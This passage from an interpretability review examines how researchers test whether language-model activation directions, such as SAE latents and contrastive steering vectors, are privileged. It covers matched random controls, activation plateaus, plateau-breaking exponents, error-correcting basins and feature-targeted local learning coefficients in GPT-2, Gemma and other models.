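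When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the ordinary SAE's error, the KL divergence rose at about the same rate as for mixtures. When they moved activations along an end-to-end SAE's error, the divergence stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. The distance chosen for a comparison could therefore determine which kind of error appears to have the larger effect.

All of these results are averages from one small model, and most come from a single layer. Lee and Heimersheim looked at some individual curves, where mixtures had a less clear advantage over isotropic directions.

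### Earlier conclusions that no longer hold

Gurnee's result is now weak evidence that SAEs make unusually harmful errors. SAE reconstructions do disturb the model, but other changes of the same size in the same high-variance dimensions disturb it about as much. Evidence that SAE directions beat isotropic ones is also weaker than it seemed. Lindsey's conclusion is less affected because he also tried stronger controls.

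Lee and Heimersheim's results also cast doubt on Heimersheim's own earlier work. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a generated one. They treated the direction towards a real activation as a rough substitute for a feature direction, so they took the result as evidence that models respond more readily along features. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the result when they used differences between activations, but found hardly any gap between real and generated mixtures. Heimersheim then added a note to the original post saying he was less confident in it and that the choice of baseline might explain much of the effect.

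This explanation is incomplete. Both of the original directions subtract the current activation, so subtraction alone can't make one of them stronger. The destination may matter. A push along the real difference ends at an activation that some text produces and for which the model makes a definite prediction, while a push along the generated difference ends at an artificial one. Mixtures have no such destination. Whether or not the destination matters, the original experiment doesn't show that the model responds specially to feature directions.

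SAE directions also do poorly in models other than GPT-2. *Finding features in transformers* tested them in three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using differences between random real activations as controls, and found that they mostly behaved like random directions. The results changed little whether the latents were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class of prompt, or chosen at random. Differences of means did beat these controls, so a direction can pass this test.

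### What a fair comparison has to match

Researchers usually match the size of two perturbations by their length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, argue for matching the disturbance instead. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v,

KL ≈ ½c²s(v)

where s(v) is the output's overall sensitivity to that direction. Two pushes of equal length can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues adjust the length of each push until the average KL divergence on unrelated prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11, and only then compare the effects on the behaviour of interest.

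This is a good way to test whether a direction controls a particular behaviour. It can't test whether the model is unusually sensitive to a direction, which was Lee and Heimersheim's question, because it makes the overall disturbance equal before the comparison. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses some controls matched by length and others matched by KL divergence, and its steering vectors clearly beat both.

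Few papers choose random directions that match the covariance or, better still, how much the model uses a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projects out a small subspace while fine-tuning a model and compares this with projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension. In a stream of 5,120 dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace holds about k/5,120 of the squared length, and the chosen subspace holds much more. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison therefore doesn't show whether this particular subspace matters or whether removing any heavily used one would have the same effect.

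*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses only isotropic random directions for comparison. It finds no systematic effect from them and attributes the effect of the abstention direction to its specific orientation. The experiment rules out the length of the push as an explanation, but many other directions in high-variance dimensions might have the same effect.

*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tries to suppress personal information in a model's output, raises the concern that isotropic controls can be too strong rather than too weak. An isotropic push may move the activation somewhere that real activations never go, and so damage predictions for reasons unrelated to the feature. The paper therefore adds a control that uses the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE, with the same size at each token. This control can show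 that the chosen latent's effect is unusual for a latent, but it doesn't test whether the SAE's latents differ from other directions.

Researchers can also build the control the same way as the candidate, but with scrambled labels. For a difference of means, they swap the two prompts in each pair with probability one half, then average the differences as before. This keeps the prompts, the covariance and the method, but it can also keep much of the direction under test. Luo and colleagues measured how much, using a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. They compared this vector, which raised their behaviour score by 4.23, with 320 directions of each of three kinds, all matched in KL divergence.

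| Control | Typical size of cosine with the vector | Effect exceeded by 5% of draws | Draws that beat the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Scrambled labels | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The four scrambled directions that beat the vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they pointed in much the same direction. Suppose each of n differences has a component of size p along the vector and a total length of q. With random signs, their average has a typical component of p/√n along the vector and a typical length of q/√n. The cosine is then about p/q for any n, so collecting more prompts doesn't reduce the overlap. Averaged random differences from ordinary text avoid most of it, because the texts in each pair don't systematically differ in the concept.

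Across all 960 directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect. Isotropic directions averaged 26%, so even a generic disturbance moved the score the intended way. The result covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues calculated the cosines only after seeing the effects. But it shows that a vector can easily outperform isotropic controls even when many quite different directions have most of its effect.

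The control also has to make the same kind of change to the original activation as the candidate does. If a test adds a direction, the control should add one too, which is a reason to use mixtures. If a test ablates an active latent, the control should remove an equally large part of the activation that is unrelated to that latent, such as the scaled contribution of another active latent. A mixture would be too weak a control for ablation, for the same reason that a difference is too strong a control for an added direction.

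Selecting a direction for its large effect can undo all of this matching. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 directions and reports the one with the largest effect. If the effects were normally distributed and none of the directions was a feature, the largest would still typically be 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A fair test compares the reported direction with the best of 1,000 random directions, or retests it on new prompts. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model, describes its strongest control as one that tests the selection procedure as well as the result.

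The number of random directions limits how strong the conclusion can be. With 20 random directions, as in *How Far Can You Steer?*, a candidate that beats every one has a p-value of 1/21, or about 5%. Luo and colleagues first tried 100 directions of each kind, but after correcting for the three comparisons, the p-value could not fall below 3%. They needed at least 299 of each kind to reach 1%. The persona-subspace experiment used a single random subspace and repeated the fine-tuning three times, which measures variation in training but not variation among random subspaces.

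## Small perturbations, plateaus and privileged directions

The tests so far compare the size of a direction's effect with that of a control. The theory of superposition also predicts how the effect grows as the change gets larger. If a network computes with more features than it has dimensions, it should barely react to small changes in most directions and should react sooner to changes along its features. Measurements published in 2026 agree with this prediction in six language models, but the difference is small and has other possible explanations.

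### Interference and error correction

In superposition, each active feature slightly shifts the readings of the others. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that also compute with such features, for example by working out which pairs are present together. In its models, each feature is either 0 or 1, and every reading must be within a small error ε of the true value. Each computation step adds to the error, which could grow exponentially over many layers.

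They solve this by following each step with a layer that only reduces the error in the readings. It takes in features with an error of ε and outputs them with an error many times smaller. They prove that a network of width d can then run computations on about d^1.5 features (ignoring logarithmic factors) through a great many steps, using two layers per step. The proof assumes that only a few features are active at once.

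For a single reading t, a simple clean-up function is

g(t) = 2 ReLU(t − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(t − 0.75)

This turns any reading below 0.25 into 0 and any reading above 0.75 into 1, so errors of 0.1 disappear. A network in superposition has too few neurons to do this separately for each feature. The paper's construction is more complicated but serves the same purpose.

Suppose GPT-2 small had 20,000 features and cleaned up all of them in this way. A push along an inactive feature's direction would start to have an effect at a length of 0.25. An isotropic random push shifts a typical reading by only 3.6% of the push's length. The largest upward shift among the 20,000 readings would typically be about 14%, so the random push would have no effect until its length reached about 1.7. A push along an equal mixture of two perpendicular feature directions shifts each of their readings by 71% of the push's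 length, so it would start to have an effect at 0.35.

The theory therefore predicts a plateau around each activation, a range of small perturbations that hardly change later activations. The plateau should be shorter along a single feature than along a mixture of features, and longest along a random direction.

This prediction applies to networks with several layers of computation. According to *Circuits in superposition 2*, the largest errors in its construction appear only from the second layer onwards, so a network with one computational layer doesn't need to suppress them.

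Hänni and colleagues also give a reason to prefer such tests to probing. They prove that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable. A probe could then find a combination such as "French and about cooking" in a network that does not use it.

### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on ten-token texts, changed the residual stream at the last token just before the second layer, and measured the KL divergence of the output. They compared real activations with artificial ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance, rotating both kinds towards random directions while keeping their length constant.

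When the rotation started from a real activation, the divergence barely changed until about 40°, but it rose immediately when the rotation started from an artificial one. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a real activation contains roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000, and that a random perturbation adds a little of very many features, each too weak to pass an error-correction threshold.

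Their second experiment, which compared directions, had the control problem described earlier. They also tested whether the direction towards another real activation was a local peak of sensitivity. The model was more sensitive to this direction than to its mixtures with two random directions, but two is very few in a 768-dimensional space. Heimersheim and Mendel expected that it would not be a peak in around 100 dimensions, because such a direction is itself a mixture of many features.

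They also cautioned that the plateaus just show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", which happens to match the theory. Hänni and colleagues likewise call plateaus weak evidence for error correction.

Models seem to learn plateaus during training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually from one real activation to another after the first layer and recorded the change in output. They found regions in which the output hardly changed, with sharp boundaries between them. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts tended to fall in different regions. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched sign along it,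 so the regions are much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space.

If SAE latents are the model's features, adding up a plausible set of them should produce an activation with its own plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) with two kinds of synthetic activation. For the simpler kind, they replaced each active latent in a real activation with another that is active about equally often, keeping the value the same. For the structured kind, they also reproduced the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others.

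They first pushed real activations towards each type of target and recorded where the last layer's activation changed fastest.

| Target of the push | Average distance at which the response is steepest |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured synthetic activation | 21.7 |
| Simple synthetic activation | 24.8 |
| Gaussian activation | 26.2 |

The structured activations behaved much like real ones, but part of their advantage over the simple ones came from being closer to the starting point. All of these pushes also subtract the current activation, as in the 2024 comparison. When Giglemiani and colleagues used the synthetic activations as starting points instead, real activations had clearly flatter plateaus than either synthetic kind. The SAE's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference. So even a sum of latents with realistic values, frequencies and angles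 lacks something that affects the later layers.

Activations at this point in GPT-2 small have a length of about 56, and the real activations in these experiments were on average a distance of about 40 from their targets. Rotating an activation of that length by 40° moves it by about 38. So a random change can be nearly as large as the distance between the activations of two unrelated texts and still have little effect on the output.

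Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the parts of the model that produce the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, they moved gradually between the activations of two prompts that differed only in the last token. Some pairs of prompts had no plateaus. In the others, each successive layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary. Holding the MLP layers' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention layers' outputs fixed made little difference. This fits the theory, in which MLP layers do the error correction, but MLP layers would be a likely cause of any strongly non-linear effect.

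### The plateau-breaking angle

Plateaus alone don't identify features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the more specific prediction that a model responds sooner to a single feature than to a mixture of two. They call this property feature-specific error correction.

Their main experiments use Google's Gemma-2-9B. They take the activation x at layer 2, on the last token of a five-token web text, and rotate it towards a candidate direction:

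x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · u

Here u is the part of the candidate direction perpendicular to x, rescaled to length 1. Because cos²α + sin²α = 1, the activation keeps its original length at every angle. The researchers then run the remaining layers on the rotated activation and measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved from its original value. They repeat this for 30 texts and take the median.

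The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. They first tried a single threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. Sensitivity, measured by KL divergence, varied by a factor of up to about 70. The name "plateau-breaking angle" is slightly misleading, because half the maximum response is well beyond the flat part of the curve. However, halving or doubling the threshold didn't change the conclusion.

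To mix two directions, they first make them perpendicular to each other and then combine them:

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

An angle φ of 0° gives the first direction, 90° gives the second, and 45° gives an equal mixture. Making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them, so the researchers use only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

### The exponent p

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim model the response to a change v as

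R(v) = F(w₁|f₁ · v|^p + w₂|f₂ · v|^p + …)

where the f's are privileged directions, each w is the model's sensitivity to one of them, and F is some function of the total. A higher exponent p gives more weight to changes concentrated in one direction. For a mixture of two candidates, they assume that all the other terms are negligible. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles along the two directions alone, the angle α for a mixture satisfies

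(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. In these scaled coordinates the curve is a circle when p is 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. The researchers measure the plateau-breaking angle for many values of φ and find the p that fits best. For a wealth direction and a gender direction, the best-fitting p was 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2% away from the curve.

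The equal mixture gives a feel for what p means. Suppose both directions break the plateau at the same angle α₀. At 45°, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2, so

2 · (sin α / (√2 sin α₀))^p = 1

sin α / sin α₀ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This ratio is 1.00 when p = 2, about 1.06 when p = 2.4, and approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30°, the mixture breaks it at 30° when p = 2, at 32° when p = 2.4, and at 45° in the limit. In the limit, the thresholds are completely independent, as in the clean-up example, where the push had to grow from 0.25 to 0.35.

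The equation divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle, so p doesn't depend on how strongly the model responds to either direction. Two directions can have very large effects and still have an exponent of 2. This makes p less vulnerable to the problem with isotropic controls described earlier.

By the same scaling, a mixture of two directions can have more effect than one of them even when p is above 2. If the two directions break the plateau at angles whose sines are 0.3 and 0.6, their equal mixture at p = 2.4 breaks it at a sine of 0.39, well before the weaker direction does. A p above 2 implies only that the mixture breaks the plateau later than it would at p = 2, and here the difference is slight, since the sine at p = 2 would be 0.38.

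### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

When p = 2, the total inside F can be written as

vᵀAv, with A = w₁f₁f₁ᵀ + w₂f₂f₂ᵀ + …

A is a symmetric matrix with d rows and d columns, regardless of the number of features. It has d perpendicular axes, each with its own sensitivity, and the sensitivity along any other direction is a weighted average of these. At most d directions can therefore stand out from their mixtures, which is too few to include all 20,000 features of a model with 768 dimensions.

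If the features are equally weighted and point in random directions, then with p = 2 a push of length 1 along one feature contributes 1 through that feature and about 26 through its small overlaps with all the others. A push of the same length along a random direction also contributes about 26 through overlaps, so the total for the feature is only 4% higher. Raising the overlaps to a higher power makes them count for much less. With p = 3, the totals are 2.5 for the feature and 1.5 for the random direction, and with p = 4 they are about 1.1 and 0.1.

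Even without superposition, a model with two perpendicular features cannot respond more to each feature than to every mixture of them when p = 2. If the features have weights of 4 and 1, their equal mixture has a sensitivity of 2.5, which is higher than the weaker feature's. If the weights are equal, every direction in the plane has the same sensitivity.

### Exponents for features and controls

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p for three types of candidate feature and three types of control. The contrastive candidates are differences of means for 33 concepts: 14 general ones (such as tense, honesty and sentiment), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The researchers discarded pairs that were too similar, which left 318 pairs. The SAE candidates are the 33 most active latents in a public SAE for the same layer. The third type comes from MELBO, a method that searches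 for directions with large downstream effects. The intervals in the table account for many pairs sharing a direction, and the last column applies the formula for an equal mixture to the mean.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra push needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
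| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Averaged random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive result is the most convincing. Its interval is well separated from the interval for averaged random differences, the most demanding control. Principal components have an exponent close to 2, so high variance alone doesn't produce the effect. The evidence for MELBO directions is weak, because their interval begins at 2.01 and overlaps the intervals of all three controls. MELBO also searches for directions with large effects, so it will tend to find any peaks in the response. A mixture of two peaks will tend to be less sensitive than either, so an exponent above 2 would be unsurprising even if the peaks were not features.

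For contrastive directions, the result held in five other open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held when the researchers perturbed later layers, measured the response at different layers or by KL divergence, added the direction instead of rotating towards it, or started from Chinese text or code. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. The SAE result, however, comes only from Gemma-2-9B.

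The researchers then tilted the contrastive directions gradually towards random ones, using 40 pairs and four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This test is useful because a direction's effect alone doesn't distinguish it well from its neighbours. The steady fall suggests that the contrastive directions are closer than their random neighbours to something the model treats specially. They may not be the best directions available, since nobody knows whether tilting them some other way would raise the exponent.

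### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested their method on a toy network whose features are known. The network comes from Vaintrob's *A Tale of Three Theories* (2026), which treats the interference problem as equivalent to reconstructing a sparse input from a noisy copy. The clean input has one coordinate for each feature, with two set to 1 and the rest to 0. The network receives a copy with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate, and has to recover the clean input using only 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features.

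The network computes

y = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · Ex)

where E is a sparse random matrix whose non-zero entries are 1 or −1. The researchers don't train E. They choose how sparse it is and tune the two constants, c_in and c_out. The cubed tanh function does the error correction, because it shrinks small values far more than large ones. It turns 0.1 into about 0.001, for example, but 2 into about 0.9.

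For true feature directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and highest when there were most features per neuron. In one example with 8,192 features, pushes along either of two single features crossed the threshold at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, pushes along an equal mixture of the two at 4.70, and pushes along random directions at 5.93. As the researchers tilted the directions away from the true features, p fell towards 2, and at a cosine of about 0.8 it was already 2.3–2.6.

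Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim infer that the exponents in language models could be low because the candidate directions are imperfect. If the contrastive directions are only roughly aligned with the model's features, the exponent for the features themselves could be much higher than 2.4. Assuming that all other features contribute nothing may also lower the estimate. In the earlier example with 20,000 features and a true exponent of 3, the total was 2.5 along one feature. Along an equal mixture of two, it would be about 2.2, because the overlaps with other features still contribute 1.5. The mixture would need a push only 4% longer to have the same effect, so the two-term equation would give an exponent of about 2.3.

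The toy network is good evidence that the method can detect error correction where it exists, but much weaker evidence about language models, because its designers built the error correction in. Each feature also has its own input coordinate, so the directions the researchers perturb are perpendicular, unlike features in a residual stream that has more features than dimensions. The researchers rely little on the specific values for similar reasons.

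### Robustness without superposition

Plateaus could simply result from the model learning to be robust. A model often has to give the same answer to many slightly different inputs, such as the same maths question after different worked examples. These inputs produce slightly different activations, and a model that responded strongly to every small difference would make mistakes. Training should therefore produce plateaus around common activations, whether or not the model stores more features than it has dimensions.

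Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that general robustness doesn't explain why contrastive directions have a higher exponent than the controls. The model must also respond to some directions differently than to mixtures of them, but this doesn't require superposition. A network with 500 perpendicular features in 768 dimensions and a separate threshold for each would also have an exponent above 2. The measured exponents are evidence for privileged directions, but only indirect evidence for computation in superposition.

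### Returning to where real activations lie

Alternatively, real activations may occupy a small, curved part of the space, and the layers may move nearby points back towards it. The model would then correct errors without a fixed set of feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention this possibility, and newer work gives it some support.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) studied open models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It passed circles of equal-length activations through several layers and measured how much the layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Real activations were in compressed regions, which the paper calls basins. On a circle through two real activations, there was usually a stretched region between them, so the layers pushed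 the two apart. Artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier between two activations distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99 or higher, depending on the model.

Real activations generally grew longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrank at first and then, after more layers, began to grow at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the artificial activations towards regions where real ones lie. They inferred this movement partly from the changes in length, so the evidence isn't direct proof that the artificial activations came to represent plausible text.

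The basins seem to affect behaviour. When the researchers moved only the first token of an answer into a "refusal" basin, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused to explain why the sky is blue. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adjusting each push so that it ended at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time with this method, versus 74.8% with the best fixed push.

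These results suggest another explanation for the contrastive exponents. The difference between the means for Chinese and English points from one basin towards another, while an average of random differences doesn't point towards any particular basin. The model might respond sooner to the first because it leads towards another basin, rather than because a later layer uses that direction.

But a simple version of this explanation has trouble explaining mixtures of directions. An activation for a poor woman is as realistic as one for a poor person, so a mixture of the wealth and gender directions should also lead to a region with real activations. To check this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma-2-9B with both directions as it continued a sentence about meeting someone, and the model wrote about a homeless woman. The exponent for this pair was still 2.40.

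If the model has fixed feature directions, p should be similar wherever the activation starts, whereas if the basins are responsible, p should depend on which other basins are nearby. The contrastive result held for English, Chinese and code, which slightly favours fixed directions. However, each plateau-breaking angle comes from a median over 30 texts, which could hide large differences between individual activations.

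### Selected latents and high-exponent directions

The SAE result depends on which latents the researchers chose. They used the 33 most active of the roughly 16,000 latents in that SAE, about 0.2%, and we have no reason to assume these are typical. Very active latents may represent common properties of text that the model has learned especially well, so their mean of 2.28 is weak evidence about the rest. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that SAE directions mostly behave like random ones, because that finding concerned the size of their effects.

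Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with a high exponent, which requires no labelled text. In preliminary experiments that they have not published in detail, the search found directions with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. An exponent near 2 is therefore some evidence against a candidate, though a poorly aligned estimate of a real feature could also have an exponent close to 2.

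The exponent also describes a pair of directions rather than a single one, so a high value for wealth and gender doesn't show whether both are privileged or how much each contributes. To assess one new direction, a researcher would have to pair it with many others, including some already credible features, and check that the exponent stays high.

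## Measuring how the model's weights support a direction

The tests described so far measure what later layers do with the value along a direction. Researchers can also examine the weights that compute that value. If a model has learned a feature, we might expect some of its weights to be devoted to computing it, which shouldn't be true of a random direction. Banuel Dabbah and Boag (2024), in *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions*, tested this idea on GPT-2 small. They found a large difference between SAE directions and isotropic random ones. They didn't try a stronger control, and nobody seems to have replicated the result.

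### The local learning coefficient

Their test adapts the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a measure of how complex a trained network is. Suppose that training has reached weights w* at a local minimum of the loss. Many nearby settings of the weights will have almost the same loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. This volume shrinks as ε falls, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how quickly:

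V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant. In some networks the formula also has a logarithmic factor, which doesn't change λ.

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume is 2ε^(1/2), and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. When ε is 0.0001, the first range is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. Dividing ε by 16 divides the width of the first range by 4 and the width of the second by 2.

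Losses like w⁴ occur in neural networks. For example, a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights may all be zero. If both sets of weights then grow in proportion to t, the neuron's contribution to the output grows as t², and the squared error grows as t⁴. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) studies such cases and gives the general rule that a loss growing as t^(2k) has a coefficient of 1/(2k).

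If a network has d weights and the loss rises quadratically whichever way they change, λ is d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. Doubling λ therefore gives a rough effective number of weights, and a low λ means that the weights can change in many ways without changing the loss much.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

It isn't feasible to measure V(ε) directly in a model with over 100 million weights. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander around w* and record how much the loss rises. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in which every step adds three things to the weights: a small move that lowers the loss on a batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. The estimate is

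λ̂ = nβ · (average loss during the walk − loss at w*), with β = 1/log n

where n is the number of examples in the dataset. Without the pull towards w*, the walk would settle into a distribution proportional to exp(−nβ · loss). In the one-weight examples, the average loss would then be 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so multiplying by nβ gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between layers and are among the few networks whose true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The true values are unknown for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues rely on comparisons between similar models. In an image classifier, for example, training settings that improved accuracy on new images also lowered the estimate.

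### Aiming the estimate at one direction

The LLC describes a whole network when it is computed with the usual loss. Banuel Dabbah and Boag apply it to a single direction by replacing the loss with a measure of how much the value along that direction changes. They call the result a feature-targeted LLC and test two variants.

The functional variant discards everything after the chosen layer. Its loss is the average squared difference between the values that the altered and original weights produce at that layer on the same text, so later weights can't affect it. Banuel Dabbah and Boag also apply a threshold of one standard deviation to the values, so that small values count as zero.

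The behavioural variant includes the later layers but holds their weights fixed:

1. Run the model with altered weights and record the value along the direction.
2. Run the original model up to the same layer and replace its value along the direction with the recorded one.
3. Run the remaining layers with their original weights, and measure the KL divergence from the original output.

The weights before the layer can therefore affect the output only through this one value. Banuel Dabbah and Boag also defined a variant that uses the model's ordinary loss in the last step. They did not test it because the LLC requires a local minimum, and training of large models usually ends before reaching one.

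The two variants can give conflicting results. In the earlier two-coordinate example, x₁ had a high variance but did not affect the output, so its behavioural coefficient is 0. If a single weight produces x₁, its functional coefficient is 1/2, because changing that weight changes x₁. A high functional coefficient is therefore evidence about how the model produces a value, not about whether later layers use it. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged and measures only the value's effect on later computation.

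The SAE was trained on activations alone, the functional coefficient depends on the weights before the layer, and the effect of an ablation depends on the weights after it. If all three pick out the same directions, that would be some evidence that they detect the same thing.

### Results in GPT-2 small

Banuel Dabbah and Boag took the first 500 latents of an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 small and compared their decoder directions with 500 isotropic random directions. For every measure, they found the single threshold that best separated the two groups and calculated how often it misclassified a direction. They also tried various kinds of ablation, and the table includes the two best.

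| Measure | Random directions, mean (standard deviation) | SAE directions, mean (standard deviation) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional LLC | 21.9 (2.5) | 60.7 (15.2) | 0.4% |
| Behavioural LLC | 47.8 (1.3) | 52.7 (2.7) | 8.5% |
| Mean ablation: KL divergence on the 16 strongest activations | – | – | 1% |
| Zero ablation: sparsity of the effect on the 8 strongest activations | – | – | 4.6% |

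The functional LLC puts only four of the 1,000 directions on the wrong side of the threshold. Mean ablation gets only ten wrong, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer the LLC. Ablation is also simpler. The LLC required a search for settings that made the sampling work, and the 500 estimates then took about 25 minutes on eight graphics cards, or 24 seconds of one card's time per direction.

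The need to search for good settings is a weakness of the method. Banuel Dabbah and Boag had trouble finding settings that gave reliable estimates, especially for the functional variant, where the gradients often exploded. They tried 32 combinations for each variant and picked by hand the ones with "nice-looking" graphs. They also replaced the loss L with log(1 + L). The two are nearly equal when L is small, so the replacement doesn't change the true coefficient, but it could change the estimate if the walk reaches weights with a large loss.

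The absolute LLC values are hard to take literally, so only the difference between the two groups is informative. An LLC of 60.7, for example, would correspond to about 121 effective weights, although tens of millions of weights come before layer 9.

The functional LLC and the mean-ablation effect were moderately correlated, at 0.47 among SAE directions and 0.38 among random ones. Banuel Dabbah and Boag offer two explanations, both of which could be true. Some SAE directions may approximate true features better than others and therefore score higher on both measures, or the model may use more of its weights for features that matter more for the output.

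Among the random directions, the correlation came mostly from a few with values typical of SAE directions, and there was almost no correlation among directions below the median. Banuel Dabbah and Boag suggest that these few may lie close to a feature by chance. This seems unlikely, because in the earlier example with 20,000 features, a random direction's cosine with the nearest feature was only about 0.14. Some random directions may instead have a larger share of their length in the dimensions where activations vary most.

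### Which group should score higher?

It isn't obvious that features should have higher coefficients than random directions. Suppose one weight produces the first feature and another produces the second. Each feature's direction then has a functional LLC of 1/2. A direction halfway between them depends on both weights, so its coefficient is 1. A random direction mixes very many features, so by this reasoning its coefficient should be much higher than any single feature's.

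A commenter on the post objected that if a random direction's value depends on many circuits, breaking any of them would change it, whereas a feature's value would stay the same as long as its own circuit was intact. The commenter also asked whether latents for single input tokens should have low coefficients, since producing them takes hardly any computation.

Banuel Dabbah and Boag replied that they hadn't known which result to expect. They proposed another model, in which correlated features add a similar background amount to every direction's coefficient, and a real feature's own circuit adds more. Their results fit this model better, but they agreed that more research was needed. They also pointed out that layer 9 is close to the end of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, which may have affected the comparison.

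The theory didn't predict the sign of the difference, so the result is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be. A large gap shows that SAE directions and isotropic ones differ in some way that affects the estimate, but that difference may not be a dedicated circuit. The commenter suggested a toy model in which one could work out the right coefficients in advance, which would help settle this.

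The same commenter doubted the sampling itself, having seen such estimates give obviously wrong values in some cases. The estimates had seemed to rank networks correctly, but a much simpler method can also do this by counting the ways of changing the weights that leave the loss flat to second order. This count treats a weight w with a loss of w⁴ the same as a weight with no effect, while the LLC is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second. Banuel Dabbah and Boag agreed to compare the two methods.

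### The weak control

Heimersheim commented that he expected random directions to be a weak baseline because the variance of activations is uneven. He supported another commenter's suggestion to use combinations of SAE directions instead, and proposed directions towards other activations as another option. The other commenter worried that SAE directions might lie in an interesting subspace even if no particular direction in it is meaningful. An average of several SAE directions would stay in that subspace, so if it scored as high as a single SAE direction, the test would be detecting the subspace. Banuel Dabbah and Boag did not reply to either comment.

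The objection applies to this test for a specific reason. In theory, multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the LLC, so a direction's variance shouldn't matter. But the pull towards w* makes the estimate depend on the scale. For one weight with a loss of s(w − w*)² and a pull of strength γ, the estimate works out as

λ̂ = ½ · 2nβs / (2nβs + γ)

If 2nβs equals γ, the estimate is 0.25 instead of the correct 0.5. If the value along the direction varies more widely, so that s is ten times as large, the estimate rises to about 0.45, even though the number of weights that support the direction hasn't changed.

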